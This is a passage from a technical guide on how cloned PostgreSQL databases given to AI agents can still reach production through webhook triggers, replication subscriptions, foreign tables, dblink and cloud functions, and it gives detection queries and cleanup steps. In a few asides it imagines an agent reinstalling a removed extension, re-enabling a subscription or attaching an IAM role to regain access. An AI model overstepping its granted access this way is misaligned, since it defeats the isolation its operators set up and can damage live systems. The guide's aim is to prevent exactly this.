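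A slow receiver makes the queue take longer to clear. The worker starts all 200 requests in a batch at once and waits for the slowest before starting the next batch, according to *Re-Use batch slots while worker is running through its batch* (ftyl, 2026), a proposed change to pg_net that its author closed two days later. In Supabase's documentation, the default time limit for `net.http_post` is two seconds. If one request in every batch reaches that limit, the queue's 250 batches take 500 seconds, or more than eight minutes. With a 30-second limit, they could take over two hours.

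A rollback is no longer possible by then, but someone who notices the mistake can still delete the rows waiting in the queue. After one minute at full speed, the worker has sent 12,000 requests and 38,000 remain.

Supabase's *Webhook debugging guide* warns that intense requests can cause mass timeouts. A timeout means the worker stopped waiting for a reply, but the courier may still have booked the collection. An agent that finds thousands of errors in `net._http_response` therefore shouldn't conclude that the requests failed. Sending them again could book the same collections twice.

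A statement-level trigger runs once per statement, however many rows change, so it doesn't have to send a separate request for each row. It can put all the changed rows in a single request, but this only helps if the receiver accepts a list.

### Stopping the requests

There is more time to clean up these triggers than to clean up scheduled jobs. The cleanup script only has to finish before the agent connects, as long as no job in the clone writes to the tables first.

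| Method | What it stops | What it breaks or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disable chosen triggers | The named triggers | Misses any sender that nobody identified |
| Disable all user triggers on a table | Every trigger that people created on that table | Breaks totals, audit records and other data that triggers maintain |
| Set `session_replication_role` to `replica` | Ordinary triggers in that session | Breaks foreign keys and maintained data, and misses `ALWAYS` triggers |
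| Replace the sending function | Every call to that function | Breaks code that needs a real reply, and misses other sending functions |
| Remove the extension | Every request sent through it | Breaks writes to tables whose triggers still call it |

Disabling a trigger leaves its definition in place but stops it from running. PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE* gives three forms of the command, which take a trigger's name, the word `USER` or the word `ALL`. Naming the trigger is the most precise. The shop can disable `courier_pickup` and keep the trigger that recalculates an order's total. Somebody first has to work out which triggers send requests, though, and a trigger's function may call another function that does the sending. This query lists the candidates:

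```sql
select tgrelid::regclass as table_name, tgname,
       tgenabled, tgfoid::regprocedure as function
from pg_trigger
where not tgisinternal;
```

`USER` needs no such research, but it also stops the triggers that calculate totals, write audit records or reject invalid rows, so a migration may work in the clone but fail in production. `ALL` also stops the internal triggers that PostgreSQL uses to enforce foreign keys. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, this requires superuser rights, but the permission check may not catch a mistake. In *DISABLE TRIGGER doc wrong?*, Devienne (2025) reported that a team had been using `ALL` by mistake, as an ordinary table owner, without any trouble.

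Replication software uses `session_replication_role` when it applies changes that triggers have already processed on another server. In `replica` mode, ordinary triggers don't fire. End Point Dev (2015) calls the setting all-or-nothing and considers it dangerous to let ordinary users control it. PostgreSQL's *Client Connection Defaults* adds that `replica` mode disables every foreign key check. An agent working in this mode could delete a customer without deleting the customer's orders, then spend its time fixing errors that could not have occurred in production.

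The setting may also leave the most important triggers running. A trigger marked `ENABLE ALWAYS` fires in every mode, and the PostgreSQL documentation suggests this marking for triggers that create external alerts, so that they fire on replicas too. If a team followed this advice, the setting won't stop its webhooks. In the query above, these triggers have an `A` in the `tgenabled` column. Triggers with an `R` fire only in `replica` mode, so the setting would turn them on.

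`session_replication_role` applies to one session at a time, so setting it for the cleanup script doesn't affect the agent's later connection. An administrator can make `replica` the default for the agent's role, and the agent can't change it back without the necessary privilege.

Disabling triggers on tables doesn't affect event triggers, such as one that sends a Slack alert when a column is added. In recent versions of PostgreSQL, the `event_triggers` setting can temporarily turn off all event triggers, according to *Client Connection Defaults*, begriffs open source's copy of the version 18 manual page.

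An administrator can keep the triggers running without sending requests by redefining `net.http_post` to take the same arguments and return a number without queuing anything, or to log the request instead. This also stops requests from scheduled jobs that call the function directly, which disabling triggers does not. `net.http_get` and `net.http_delete` need to be redefined too. On a hosted service, the customer may not be allowed to change pg_net's functions and would have to edit each trigger's function instead.

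An update to the extension may also undo the replacement by restoring the original function. A logical dump of the clone leaves the replacement out, because it contains only the command to install pg_net, so a copy made from that dump will send requests again. Some triggers that call the http extension use the reply, for instance to fill in a delivery zone, so the replacement has to return something plausible.

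Removing the extension is the most thorough method but also the most disruptive. Triggers are usually written in PL/pgSQL, and PostgreSQL doesn't track what PL/pgSQL functions call, so it removes pg_net without an error and leaves the triggers in place. The next update to `orders` then fails because `net.http_post` no longer exists. No request is sent, but the agent can't do its work. It may well reinstall the extension in response, if its role allows that.

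With pg_net, an administrator can also start the clone without the worker. According to Pigsty's *pg_net*, the extension has to be in `shared_preload_libraries`, so the administrator can leave it out before the first start, as with pg_cron. This should be tested with the installed version, because requests may pile up in the queue, and a worker started later would send them. pg_net also supports only one database per server, so a worker set to the wrong database leaves the same kind of backlog. This option isn't available for the http extension, which has no worker.

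For an agent's clone, replacing the function is usually the best choice, because the agent's changes still fire the same triggers and are checked against the same foreign keys as in production. An egress rule can then block requests from any sender the replacement missed.

### Addresses kept in a secret store

Teams with several environments have a related problem, since the same migration needs a different address in each one. In *supabase cron & multi envs*, Jin described a migration that created a scheduled job whose request contained a project's own address and key, and asked other Supabase users how to insert the right values in each environment.

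For webhooks, Supabase recommends storing the project's address and key in Vault, its encrypted store for secrets inside the database. An administrator does this once for each project, outside the migrations, and the trigger's function looks up both by name whenever it runs. A test project built from the same migrations therefore calls its own functions. If its Vault has no address, the write should fail, because pg_net's queue doesn't accept a request without one.

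Storing the project's address as a secret works when the migrations and secrets reach a new project separately. A physical copy contains both, and Supabase's restore also copies the root key that decrypts the secrets. The clone's trigger therefore reads production's address and calls production's function with production's key. The restore doesn't copy the Edge Functions, but the trigger can still call the originals, which are running at the stored address.

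Searching the clone's triggers for production's address wouldn't find it, because the address is stored only in Vault. Someone has to replace both values in Vault before the first write to the clone.

The trigger's function can also check a server setting that exists only in production, and send nothing if the setting is missing. On services where settings belong to a branch's compute, a new branch would then send no requests by default, provided the service lets customers define such a setting. The setting has to be in the server's configuration, because `ALTER DATABASE` would store it in PostgreSQL's system catalog tables, which a physical copy includes. `pg_basebackup` also copies a configuration file kept in the data directory, so in that case an administrator has to remove the setting from the copied file before starting the clone.

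## Replication subscriptions that connect the clone to a live publisher

A replication subscription starts when the server does, like pg_cron's scheduler. In the invented shop, a clone can take over the feed from the stock database and leave production with outdated stock levels. This risk is easy to overlook because a subscription only receives data.

### What a subscription stores

In PostgreSQL's logical replication, the publisher reads its log of changes and sends a subscriber the changes made to chosen tables. A replication slot on the publisher stores a number marking how far the subscriber has read in the log, and the publisher keeps the part that the subscriber still needs. On the subscriber, a background process called an apply worker connects to the publisher, writes the incoming changes to local tables and confirms the position it has reached. The publisher then moves the slot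 forward, so a subscriber changes the slot on the publisher even though the table data flows only one way.

The subscriber keeps its subscriptions in a system catalog. According to PostgreSQL's *pg_subscription*, each row includes these columns:

- `subconninfo` holds the connection string, meaning the publisher's address and login details. Ordinary users can't read it because it may contain a plain-text password.
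- `subslotname` holds the name of the slot on the publisher.
- `subenabled` records whether the subscription should be running.

A server has one such catalog for all its databases, so a single query lists every subscription in a clone:

```sql
select d.datname, s.subname, s.subenabled, s.subslotname
from pg_subscription s
join pg_database d on d.oid = s.subdbid;
```

A script that searches `subconninfo` for production addresses can miss some subscriptions. Since version 19, which PostgreSQL (2026) released in November, a subscription can take its connection details from a foreign server, a stored definition that foreign tables also use. `subconninfo` is then empty, but a physical copy includes the foreign server, so the clone can still connect to the publisher.

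When a physical copy starts as an ordinary server, PostgreSQL reads the catalog and starts an apply worker for each enabled subscription. The worker logs in to the publisher and requests the slot by name. The clone uses the same login and slot name as production, so the publisher cannot reliably distinguish them.

### While production holds the slot

A replication slot serves one connection at a time. While production is connected, the publisher rejects the clone's connection. In its earlier documentation, Neon warned customers to expect "slot already used" errors on these clones. After each rejection, the clone's worker stops and PostgreSQL starts another, by default about five seconds later, so one forgotten clone can try to connect about 17,000 times a day.

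These errors do little harm beyond filling the logs, and a developer who only wants to test a migration may ignore them. But the clone keeps retrying every five seconds, and it can take the slot if production disconnects. If production disconnects for two seconds, the chance that a single clone tries during that time is 2 in 5. With ten clones retrying independently, the chance that at least one connects is over 99%. Any interruption longer than five seconds gives even a single clone time to connect, and restarting a busy database server often takes longer than that.

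### How production ends up with a gap

Each subscriber records its own replication position and requests changes from that position when it connects. The publisher starts there or at the slot's confirmed position, whichever is later.

Suppose the shop's clone starts at 10:12 from a copy made at 10:00. Real log positions look like `0/19404D0`, but this example uses round numbers because they are easier to follow.

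| Time | Event | Slot's confirmed position | Production's own position | Clone's own position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The shop makes the copy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10:12 | The clone starts, and the publisher turns it away | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 10:30 | Production stops for a restart, and the clone gets the slot | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| 10:45 | The clone has applied and confirmed more changes | 1,900 | 1,400 | 1,900 |
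| 10:46 | Someone deletes the clone, and production reconnects | 1,900 | 1,400 | – |

At 10:30 the clone requests changes from position 1,000. The slot has already reached 1,400, so the publisher starts there, and the clone never receives the changes in between. Production tries to reconnect a minute later, but the publisher now rejects the connection. When production reconnects at 10:46, it requests changes from 1,400, but the publisher starts at 1,900, so production loses every change between those two positions.

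Suppose the stock database reduced the count for a lamp from 1 to 0 at position 1,600. Production still shows one lamp, so the shop can sell a lamp it doesn't have. The next change to that lamp's count will correct the error, but a product added during the gap will stay missing because the subscriber skips updates to rows it can't find. The usual measure of replication delay won't show either error, since production soon confirms the newest position again.

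PostgreSQL's developers have argued about the rule that makes this possible. In *Question about StartLogicalReplication() error path*, Davis (2021) wanted the publisher to report an error when a subscriber asks for a position that the slot has already passed, because a faulty setup could otherwise end up "silently missing data". Robert Haas and Andres Freund defended the rule. A subscriber often has nothing to store for a stretch of the log, so it can confirm that stretch without writing its own position to disk. An error would make those writes necessary and might break setups that work today. Amit Kapila added that PostgreSQL's own subscriber loses nothing because it confirms only what it has safely stored.

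Kapila's point holds when a slot has only one subscriber. A clone adds a second, and one subscriber stores the changes while the other requests them later.

The developers kept the rule but documented it, and Davis, in *Improve documentation for START_REPLICATION ... LOGICAL*, moved the publisher's message about skipping ahead from debugging output to the ordinary server log. The message reports that a position "has been already streamed" and gives the position the publisher moved on to. It also appears in healthy setups, so anyone investigating a gap has to compare its timestamp with when clones were running.

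Repairing a gap usually means copying the tables again, which can take hours if they are large. PostgreSQL's *Subscription* notes that dropping and recreating a subscription loses the record of what the subscriber already has, so the data must be synchronised again.

### The trap in DROP SUBSCRIPTION

Someone who notices the errors on a clone will probably try to remove the subscription. According to PostgreSQL's *DROP SUBSCRIPTION*, the obvious command for this normally connects to the publisher and drops the slot there too. This makes sense when retiring a subscriber, because an abandoned slot would make the publisher keep old log files until its disk filled up. On a clone, however, the command is dangerous because it can drop the slot that production needs.

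If production is connected when `DROP SUBSCRIPTION` runs, the command waits until the slot is free and then drops it. If the command seems to hang, it may be waiting for production's next restart.

Once the slot is gone, production's worker fails at every attempt, and the publisher may delete log files that production hasn't read. An administrator can create a new slot with the old name, but it starts from the current position and skips the changes production missed. The stock feed then needs a new copy of its tables.

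An early version of `DROP SUBSCRIPTION` had an option for keeping the slot. Eisentraut explains in *Remove the NODROP SLOT option from DROP SUBSCRIPTION* that it was removed because a `DROP` command shouldn't have options other than `CASCADE` and `RESTRICT`. Users who want to keep the slot now have to detach it from the subscription first. This makes the syntax tidier, but the shortest command, a plain `DROP SUBSCRIPTION`, still destroys production's slot.

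The safe order on a clone is to disable the subscription, detach the slot and then drop the subscription:

```sql
begin;
alter subscription stock_feed disable;
alter subscription stock_feed set (slot_name = none);
drop subscription stock_feed;
commit;
```

The first command stops the worker, and PostgreSQL won't detach the slot from an enabled subscription. The second removes the slot's name from the clone's subscription without touching the slot. The third then removes only the clone's record of the subscription, with one exception for unfinished table copies.

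The surrounding transaction guards against an editing mistake because PostgreSQL refuses to run `DROP SUBSCRIPTION` inside a transaction while the subscription still has a slot. If someone accidentally deletes the second line, the script fails and production keeps its slot. For the same reason, an agent can't test a plain `DROP SUBSCRIPTION` in a transaction and roll it back.

PostgreSQL's manual also advises dropping leftover slots on the publisher by hand, so that they don't fill its disk. This is good advice after a subscriber has been permanently removed, but anyone who follows it after cleaning a clone will drop production's slot.

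### The remaining risk from table synchronisation slots

A new subscription usually begins by copying the existing rows of each table. During this copy, PostgreSQL uses extra slots on the publisher, called table synchronisation slots, and drops each one when its table has caught up. It builds their names from the subscription's internal number, the table's internal number and the server's system identifier. A physical clone normally has the same three values as production, so it uses the same slot names.

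If the shop makes its clone while production is still copying a table, the clone's catalog lists that copy as unfinished. Running `DROP SUBSCRIPTION` on the clone may then connect to the publisher and drop the table's synchronisation slot, even after `slot_name` has been set to `NONE`. Production may then be unable to finish copying that table.

Until July 2026, PostgreSQL's manual said that after `slot_name = NONE`, `DROP SUBSCRIPTION` "will no longer attempt any actions on a remote host" (PostgreSQL's *DROP SUBSCRIPTION*, 2026, version 18.3). Davis (2026), in *Bug in ALTER SUBSCRIPTION ... SERVER / ... CONNECTION with broken old server*, noticed that this is true only when there are no table synchronisation slots, and treated the mismatch as an existing bug. A month later Kapila (2026), in *Doc*, called the sentence inaccurate and corrected it in the manuals for all versions back to 14.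 Only the documentation changed, so the command can still attempt remote actions when those slots exist. Engineers and language models that learned the old wording will still treat the three commands as completely safe.

This query, run in each database that has a subscription, shows whether the clone is exposed:

```sql
select srrelid::regclass as table_name, srsubstate
from pg_subscription_rel
where srsubstate <> 'r';
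```

The letter `r` means that a table is ready, so an empty result means no copies are unfinished. If the query returns rows, it is safest to block the clone's route to the publisher before dropping anything. With the slot detached, the command can finish without reaching the publisher. According to the manual, leftover synchronisation slots then need to be dropped by hand, but here they belong to production, which will drop them when it finishes its own copying.

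Leaving the subscription disabled also avoids the problem, because disabling it doesn't involve the publisher. But an agent whose role owns the subscription could re-enable it.

### How Neon changed its handling

Neon customers ran into all of this soon after Neon let them use a branch as a subscriber. Neon's *Changelog* (2024) announced the feature as a beta that August. The documentation from the beta period warned that creating, restoring or resetting a child branch copied its parent's subscriptions. If the parent's compute was suspended, the child might take over as the subscriber and leave the parent with a replication gap.

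By default, Neon suspends a compute after five minutes without activity, and receiving replicated data doesn't prevent this. A quiet period on the parent was therefore enough to free the slot for an active child, without production crashing or restarting.

Neon advised customers to run the same three commands promptly on every new, restored or reset branch. It acknowledged that this left a race, because the parent's compute might be suspended before the customer had disabled the duplicate. Cleanup scripts for scheduled jobs have the same problem, except that here the timing also depends on the parent. A platform that creates branches all day would also have had to run the commands on each one.

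By spring 2025 Neon had replaced the warning with an automatic cleanup, which its current documentation also describes. When a customer creates, resets or restores a child branch, Neon drops the inherited subscriptions before the child's compute starts. Customers no longer have to rush to remove them before the child connects to the publisher. In March 2025 Neon also added a patch to protect the parent's table synchronisation slots, which the automatic cleanup could otherwise have dropped.

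Under the new rule, anyone who wants to test replication itself on a child branch must create a new subscription there, with its own slot, and recreate it after each reset. This small amount of extra work is reasonable, since few test branches need a live feed and any of them could have damaged one. Neon's rule doesn't protect copies made outside Neon with `pg_basebackup` or a disk snapshot.

### The same fix in PostgreSQL's own tool

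PostgreSQL's developers ran into inherited subscriptions a year earlier, while preparing version 17, which introduced a tool that turns a standby server into a logical subscriber. According to PostgreSQL's *pg_createsubscriber*, this avoids the long initial copy of a large database, because the standby already has the data.

Kuroda (2024), in *pg_createsubscriber*, described a chain of three servers. Server B subscribes to server A, and server C is a standby of B. C has a copy of B's subscription to A, but the copy stays inactive because a standby doesn't start apply workers. When pg_createsubscriber converts C into an ordinary server, the copied subscription becomes active and C tries to connect to A, possibly even during the conversion.

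Kuroda first proposed changing B's subscriptions before the conversion and restoring them afterwards. Kapila objected that this could stop B from working for a while. The second version doesn't change B. It starts C with `max_logical_replication_workers = 0`, which prevents any apply worker from starting, and waits for C to become writable. It then disables each old subscription, detaches it from its slot and drops it. In a code comment in *Drop pre-existing subscriptions from the converted subscriber*, Kuroda explains that the tool mustn't drop the slot because the original subscriber still uses it.

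The order of these steps matters for the same reason as with pg_cron's `active` flag. A server setting applies from the start, but nobody can disable a subscription on C until C accepts changes, and its workers could already be running by then. Kapila added the fix to version 17 in *Drop pre-existing subscriptions from the converted subscriber*, explaining that the old workers could fetch "unwarranted data" or cause connection errors.

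The tool cleans only the databases it converts. If the server has subscriptions in two databases and the administrator names only one, the other database keeps its subscription, which becomes active when the server next starts with its normal settings. The manual's list of steps omits this cleanup, so administrators should run the catalog query afterwards.

pg_createsubscriber isn't a way to make an isolated clone, because its purpose is to leave the new server subscribed to production. Its method is still the right one for a clone. Narlapuram (2025), in *Proposal*, asked for a new setting to hold back subscriptions on a promoted standby, which might otherwise take over slots that the original server was still using. Disabling the subscriptions on the original beforehand isn't always possible, for example when restoring to an earlier point in time or during a data centre outage. Euler Taveira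 replied that `max_logical_replication_workers` already does the job, and Narlapuram accepted this. The one thing missing was a way to change it without a restart.

For a new clone that drawback hardly matters, because an administrator can add the setting before the first start. Microsoft lists a default of 4 for its PostgreSQL service and allows 0. The limit covers apply workers and the workers that copy tables.

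Setting it to 0 stops only these workers. `DROP SUBSCRIPTION` connects to the publisher from the user's session, so it can still drop production's slot. `CREATE SUBSCRIPTION` also connects directly, and by default it creates a new slot on the publisher. If an agent creates a subscription in a clone that is later deleted, nothing reads from the new slot, but the publisher keeps saving log files for it. The clone should therefore start with the setting at 0 and go through the three-command cleanup, and the agent's role shouldn't have the right to create subscriptions.

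### Slots copied from a publisher

The shop's production database might also publish changes, for instance to a reporting system. A clone made from a disk snapshot then includes the reporting system's replication slot. `pg_basebackup` leaves slots out, so clones made with it don't have this problem.

The reporting system still connects to production's address, not the clone's. The clone's copy of the slot therefore never moves forward, and the clone keeps every log file written since it was created. If an agent's tests produce 2 GB of log an hour, the clone holds 48 GB of extra files after a day, even if its tables haven't grown. The clone eventually runs out of disk space and stops accepting writes.

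This harms only the clone, but it can ruin a long test and is confusing to diagnose. An administrator can drop the slots with `pg_drop_replication_slot` after checking that they are connected to the clone and not to production. PostgreSQL's `max_slot_wal_keep_size` setting can limit how much log a slot holds back, but it is unlimited by default. Neon set it to 1 GB in January 2024, according to Neon's *Fixes & improvements* (2024). Neon also removes slots that have shown no progress for about 40 hours.

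### Subscriptions in a logical dump

A logical dump is safer because restoring it doesn't connect the clone to the publisher. `pg_dump` writes each subscription as a `CREATE SUBSCRIPTION` command with the option `connect = false`, so the restored subscription is disabled. Someone has to create a slot, enable the subscription and refresh its list of tables before any data flows. PostgreSQL made this the default because the publisher's state is unclear when somebody restores a dump. Only a superuser's dump includes subscriptions, and other users get a warning that `pg_dump` has skipped them.

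The restored subscription still has production's connection string and slot name, so two of the earlier dangers remain. A developer who follows the activation instructions will find that the slot already exists. If they skip creating the slot and enable the subscription, the clone starts competing with production for it.

The second danger is that a plain `DROP SUBSCRIPTION` connects to the publisher and drops the named slot, even if the restored subscription has never been active. A developer cleaning up a clone that has caused no trouble could therefore cut off production's stock feed. Running `pg_dump` with `--no-subscriptions`, or deleting the `CREATE SUBSCRIPTION` commands before loading the file, avoids both dangers.

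## Foreign tables and other database functions that reach live systems

Unlike a subscription, a foreign table does nothing until a statement uses it. In the invented shop, the agent's clean-up script deleted from a foreign table in the clone, which removed rows from the warehouse's live database. The clone held only a definition of where to find those rows.

### What makes up a foreign table

PostgreSQL databases usually reach each other's tables through postgres_fdw, an extension that comes with PostgreSQL. FDW stands for foreign-data wrapper, the code that translates SQL into requests to another system. According to PostgreSQL's *postgres_fdw*, an administrator installs the extension and then creates a foreign server, a user mapping and a foreign table. In the shop they might look like this:

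```sql
create server warehouse foreign data wrapper postgres_fdw
  options (host 'warehouse.internal', dbname 'warehouse');

create user mapping for shop_app server warehouse
  options (user 'shop_writer', password '<warehouse password>');

create foreign table shipments (
  id bigint, order_id bigint, status text, shipped_at timestamptz
) server warehouse;
```

The foreign server holds the remote database's address. The user mapping links a local role to an account on the remote database, and the foreign table gives the remote table a local name and a list of columns.

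A physical copy contains all three definitions, so the clone's `shipments` connects to the same warehouse with the same login. A logical dump contains them as SQL commands, and restoring it unedited may contact the warehouse immediately. For example, if the shop has a materialized view (a stored query result) based on `shipments`, `pg_dump` doesn't save the view's rows, so the restore reruns the query to fill it. Supabase warns about restoring logical backups that contain such views.

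### From an update in the clone to a row in the warehouse

Suppose the agent logs in to the clone as `shop_app` and cancels the shipment for order 20417:

```sql
update shipments set status = 'cancelled' where order_id = 20417;
```

1. The clone's server finds that `shipments` is a foreign table on the foreign server `warehouse`.
2. It looks up the user mapping for `shop_app`. If that role had no mapping, it would look for one defined for `public`, which covers every role.
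3. postgres_fdw connects to the warehouse database and logs in as `shop_writer`. By default it keeps the connection open for the rest of the session.
4. It opens a transaction there and sends the update.
5. The warehouse's server checks the privileges of `shop_writer`, changes the row and runs any triggers on its own table.
6. The agent commits, and postgres_fdw commits the transaction in the warehouse.

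The agent gets `UPDATE 1`, as it would for a local table, but the warehouse stops packing a real customer's parcel. Triggers in the warehouse's database may have further side effects, and disabling triggers in the clone doesn't disable those.

### What commit and rollback do in the warehouse

postgres_fdw rolls back the warehouse's transaction if the agent rolls back its own, but once the agent commits, the change in the warehouse is permanent. Deleting the clone or resetting the branch discards only the clone's storage, so the warehouse's staff would have to repair the row from their own backups or logs.

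A transaction can also commit in the warehouse but not in the clone. PostgreSQL doesn't support two-phase commit, in which every database confirms that it can commit before any of them does, for postgres_fdw's remote transactions. postgres_fdw commits in the warehouse just before the clone commits, so a crash between the two leaves the change only in the warehouse. An agent that looks at the clone's tables afterwards could reasonably conclude that nothing had happened. If a transaction uses two foreign servers, one may commit and the other fail.

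Even a transaction that the agent rolls back can disrupt the warehouse while it is open. postgres_fdw sends a whole `DELETE` to the remote server only if that server can evaluate all its conditions, and it doesn't send functions whose results can change, such as `now()`. If the clean-up script compares `shipped_at` with `now()` to find shipments older than 90 days in a table of 2 million rows, postgres_fdw fetches every row so that the clone can check the dates. This takes 20,000 fetches at the default of 100 rows each. Because the statement is a `DELETE`, postgres_fdw also locks each row it fetches. Once it has fetched them all, the warehouse's staff can't update any shipment until the agent's transaction finishes.

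### Why an agent may not notice

A statement can change a foreign table without naming it. PostgreSQL can split a large table into partitions, each holding a range of its rows, and a partition can be a foreign table. Suppose the shop keeps this year's `stock_history` locally and earlier years on the warehouse's server. Deleting old rows from `stock_history` then deletes them on that server.

Correcting a row's date can also move it from a local partition to a foreign one, according to PostgreSQL's *CREATE FOREIGN TABLE* documentation. Changing the date back fails, because PostgreSQL can't move rows out of a foreign partition. A table with a unique index can't have foreign partitions, so foreign partitions are more likely in tables of logs or measurements than in a table like `orders`.

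Views and triggers can hide a foreign table too. A simple view of `shipments` accepts updates and passes them to the table. If `orders` has a trigger that removes the matching shipments, deleting a customer may delete the customer's orders through a foreign key, and then the shipments in the warehouse.

This query lists the foreign servers and their tables. It has to run in each database on the clone:

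```sql
select w.fdwname, s.srvname, s.srvoptions,
       t.ftrelid::regclass as table_name, t.ftoptions
from pg_foreign_server s
join pg_foreign_data_wrapper w on w.oid = s.srvfdw
left join pg_foreign_table t on t.ftserver = s.oid;
```

It includes servers without tables because a subscription or a function may use them. A second query finds the views that read foreign tables directly:

```sql
select distinct r.ev_class::regclass as view_name,
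       t.ftrelid::regclass as foreign_table
from pg_depend d
join pg_rewrite r on r.oid = d.objid
join pg_foreign_table t on t.ftrelid = d.refobjid
where d.classid = 'pg_rewrite'::regclass
  and d.refclassid = 'pg_class'::regclass;
```

The catalog `pg_inherits` shows which foreign tables are partitions, and `pg_user_mappings` lists the mappings.

An agent can also check a single statement with `EXPLAIN VERBOSE`, which doesn't run the statement but shows the SQL that postgres_fdw would send. It doesn't show what a trigger's function would do. To catch that, the agent can run the statement in a transaction and call `postgres_fdw_get_connections()` before committing. Since PostgreSQL 18, the result shows whether the current transaction has used each connection. The statement has already run in the warehouse by then, so this check suits only small changes.

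### Foreign tables that represent web services

Supabase Wrappers is a set of extensions that present outside services as foreign tables. One of them covers the payment company Stripe. According to Supabase, it allows these operations, alongside those of some other wrappers:

| Foreign table or service | Read | Insert | Update | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
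| Stripe charges, balance, disputes and invoices | Yes | No | No | No |
| Paddle products | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Snowflake | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SQL Server | Yes | No | No | No |

An agent can't charge a card by inserting a row into the charges table, but it can delete live customers. Stripe cancels a customer's active subscriptions when it deletes the customer, and the deletion is permanent. Supabase's *Stripe Wrapper* also describes subscriptions and invoices as writable, but the documentation's table contradicts this for invoices. A test with a Stripe test account would show what the installed version allows.

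A rollback probably won't undo changes made through the foreign table. In Code Maven's copy of the project's introduction, the wrapper outline includes functions to insert, update and delete rows, but none to commit or roll back. The outline omits some optional functions, but Stripe's API can't delay a deletion until a database transaction commits, so it is safest to assume that each change takes effect as soon as the statement reaches that row.

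After a Supabase restore into a new project, the foreign data wrappers can still decrypt any API keys they store in Vault. A wrapper runs only when a SQL statement uses it, but a copied pg_cron job can run such a statement before anybody connects.

The Stripe wrapper's foreign server has an option for the API's base address, so an administrator can point it at a mock Stripe API. For Paddle's products, Supabase requires the `rowid_column` option before the table accepts writes, so removing it in the clone should leave the table readable but not writable.

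### dblink commits by itself

dblink is an older PostgreSQL extension that sends SQL to another database through a function call. According to PostgreSQL's *dblink_exec*, that function runs any command that returns no rows, and the call itself can contain the connection details. The clone then needs neither a foreign server nor a user mapping, and the catalog queries above find nothing.

```sql
begin;
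select dblink_exec(
  'host=warehouse.internal dbname=warehouse
   user=shop_writer password=<warehouse password>',
  'delete from shipments where status = ''cancelled''');
rollback;
```

The shipments stay deleted because dblink opens a connection just for this command, and the warehouse commits the deletion before the clone reaches `rollback`. With postgres_fdw, the rollback would have restored the rows. An agent probably wouldn't write such a call itself, but it may run an existing function that contains one. The statement also starts with `SELECT`, so it looks like a harmless read.

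### Functions that call cloud services

Amazon's Aurora PostgreSQL can run code on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand. AWS (2020) introduced the feature with an example function that emails customers whenever their address in the database changes. If an agent reformatted 40,000 addresses in a clone, the same set-up could send 40,000 emails.

The database function `aws_lambda.invoke` waits for the Lambda function's result by default but can also start it without waiting. A rollback doesn't cancel the call in either mode. Franck Pachot, writing for the consultancy dbi services, tested this on Aurora's MySQL version in December 2020 with a trigger that called Lambda without waiting. After he updated a value from 1 to 42 and rolled back, Lambda's log still contained the change to 42. In a second test, the function had already run about half a minute before the transaction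 committed. Pachot recommends putting such calls in a procedure with a descriptive name instead of a trigger, so that a plain `UPDATE` doesn't also call Lambda.

Other AWS extensions export query results to files in Amazon's S3 storage or send text to a machine-learning model. An export from a clone can replace a file that production wrote under the same name. A model query changes no records, but it sends customer data to another service and adds to the bill.

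To work in a clone, these calls mainly need an IAM role, a set of AWS permissions that an administrator attaches to the database cluster. AWS says that the `aws_lambda` extension gives the cluster no new capabilities without the role and a network route. AWS stores the attachment outside the database, so it doesn't appear in the clone's tables or privileges.

The evidence suggests that a new Aurora clone starts without the role, but it isn't conclusive. AWS's *Cloning a volume for an Amazon Aurora DB cluster* describes the clone as a new cluster that inherits the main user's name and password, and doesn't mention IAM roles. For databases that span several regions, AWS tells customers to attach the Lambda role to each cluster separately, so the role belongs to a cluster and doesn't travel with the data. On AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, a user reported that a copy made for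 an upgrade hadn't inherited its role for S3. That is a different kind of copy, and another user there said that it reused the roles for monitoring. This command shows what a particular clone has:

```
aws rds describe-db-clusters --db-cluster-identifier shop-clone \
  --query 'DBClusters[].AssociatedRoles'
```

Amazon RDS attaches roles to individual instances, so `describe-db-instances` gives the same information there. Aurora MySQL also needs a server parameter that names the role, according to AWS's *Associating an IAM role with an Amazon Aurora MySQL DB cluster*. A clone that shares production's parameter group already has this parameter and lacks only the role attachment.

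An agent with access to the AWS account could reconnect a clone to production's files by attaching a missing role. It might do so because the error message for S3 imports, which a user posted in AWS re:Post's *Aurora Serverless v2 can't access s3Import credentials on resume*, includes an instruction to make sure that the role is attached.

A clone may already have a network route to live systems. For a public cluster, AWS's instructions for Lambda include a rule that allows outgoing traffic on port 443 to every IPv4 address. A clone in the same security group (Amazon's name for a set of network rules) can therefore reach Stripe, the courier or almost any other web service.

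### Programs that run on the database server

PostgreSQL's `COPY` command normally moves data between a table and a file. `COPY ... TO PROGRAM` instead sends the data to a program on the server's machine. That program can do anything the server's operating-system account can do, such as upload a file or send an email. Only superusers and members of the role `pg_execute_server_program` may use `COPY ... TO PROGRAM`.

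Untrusted procedural languages give similar access. A function written in `plpython3u`, for example, can open network connections and read files like any Python program. Only a superuser can create such a function, but by default any role can call it.

Large hosting services generally don't offer either feature, so this risk mostly concerns clones on a company's own servers. A developer may well make the agent a superuser on such a clone because the database is only a copy. The agent could then run programs that the shop's application can't run in production.

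PostgreSQL doesn't record which functions contain such calls, but a text search finds many of them:

```sql
select p.oid::regprocedure as function, l.lanname as language
from pg_proc p
join pg_language l on l.oid = p.prolang
where p.prosrc ~* 'dblink|aws_|to program'
   or (not l.lanpltrusted and l.lanname not in ('c', 'internal'));
```

The results include the extensions' own functions. The search misses functions that build their commands from pieces at run time, and scheduled jobs need a separate search because their commands are stored in `cron.job`. PostgreSQL 19 added wait events for `COPY` to and from programs, so an administrator can see in `pg_stat_activity` when a session is waiting for such a program (PostgreSQL, 2026).

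### Closing the route to the warehouse

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Set `updatable` to false | `INSERT`, `UPDATE` and `DELETE` on foreign tables | `TRUNCATE`, reads and dblink |
| Drop the user mappings | Reads and writes through postgres_fdw | dblink, and new mappings by anyone who has a password |
| Point the foreign server at a test system | Reads and writes that would have reached the live system through it | Addresses written into dblink calls, and side effects of the test system |
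| Use a read-only account on the remote system | Direct writes to its tables by that account | Reads of live data, load, and other accounts |

The `updatable` option is the easiest to apply and also the easiest to get wrong. It doesn't cover `TRUNCATE`, which has its own option, `truncatable`. Both are on by default, and one command can turn them off for a whole foreign server:

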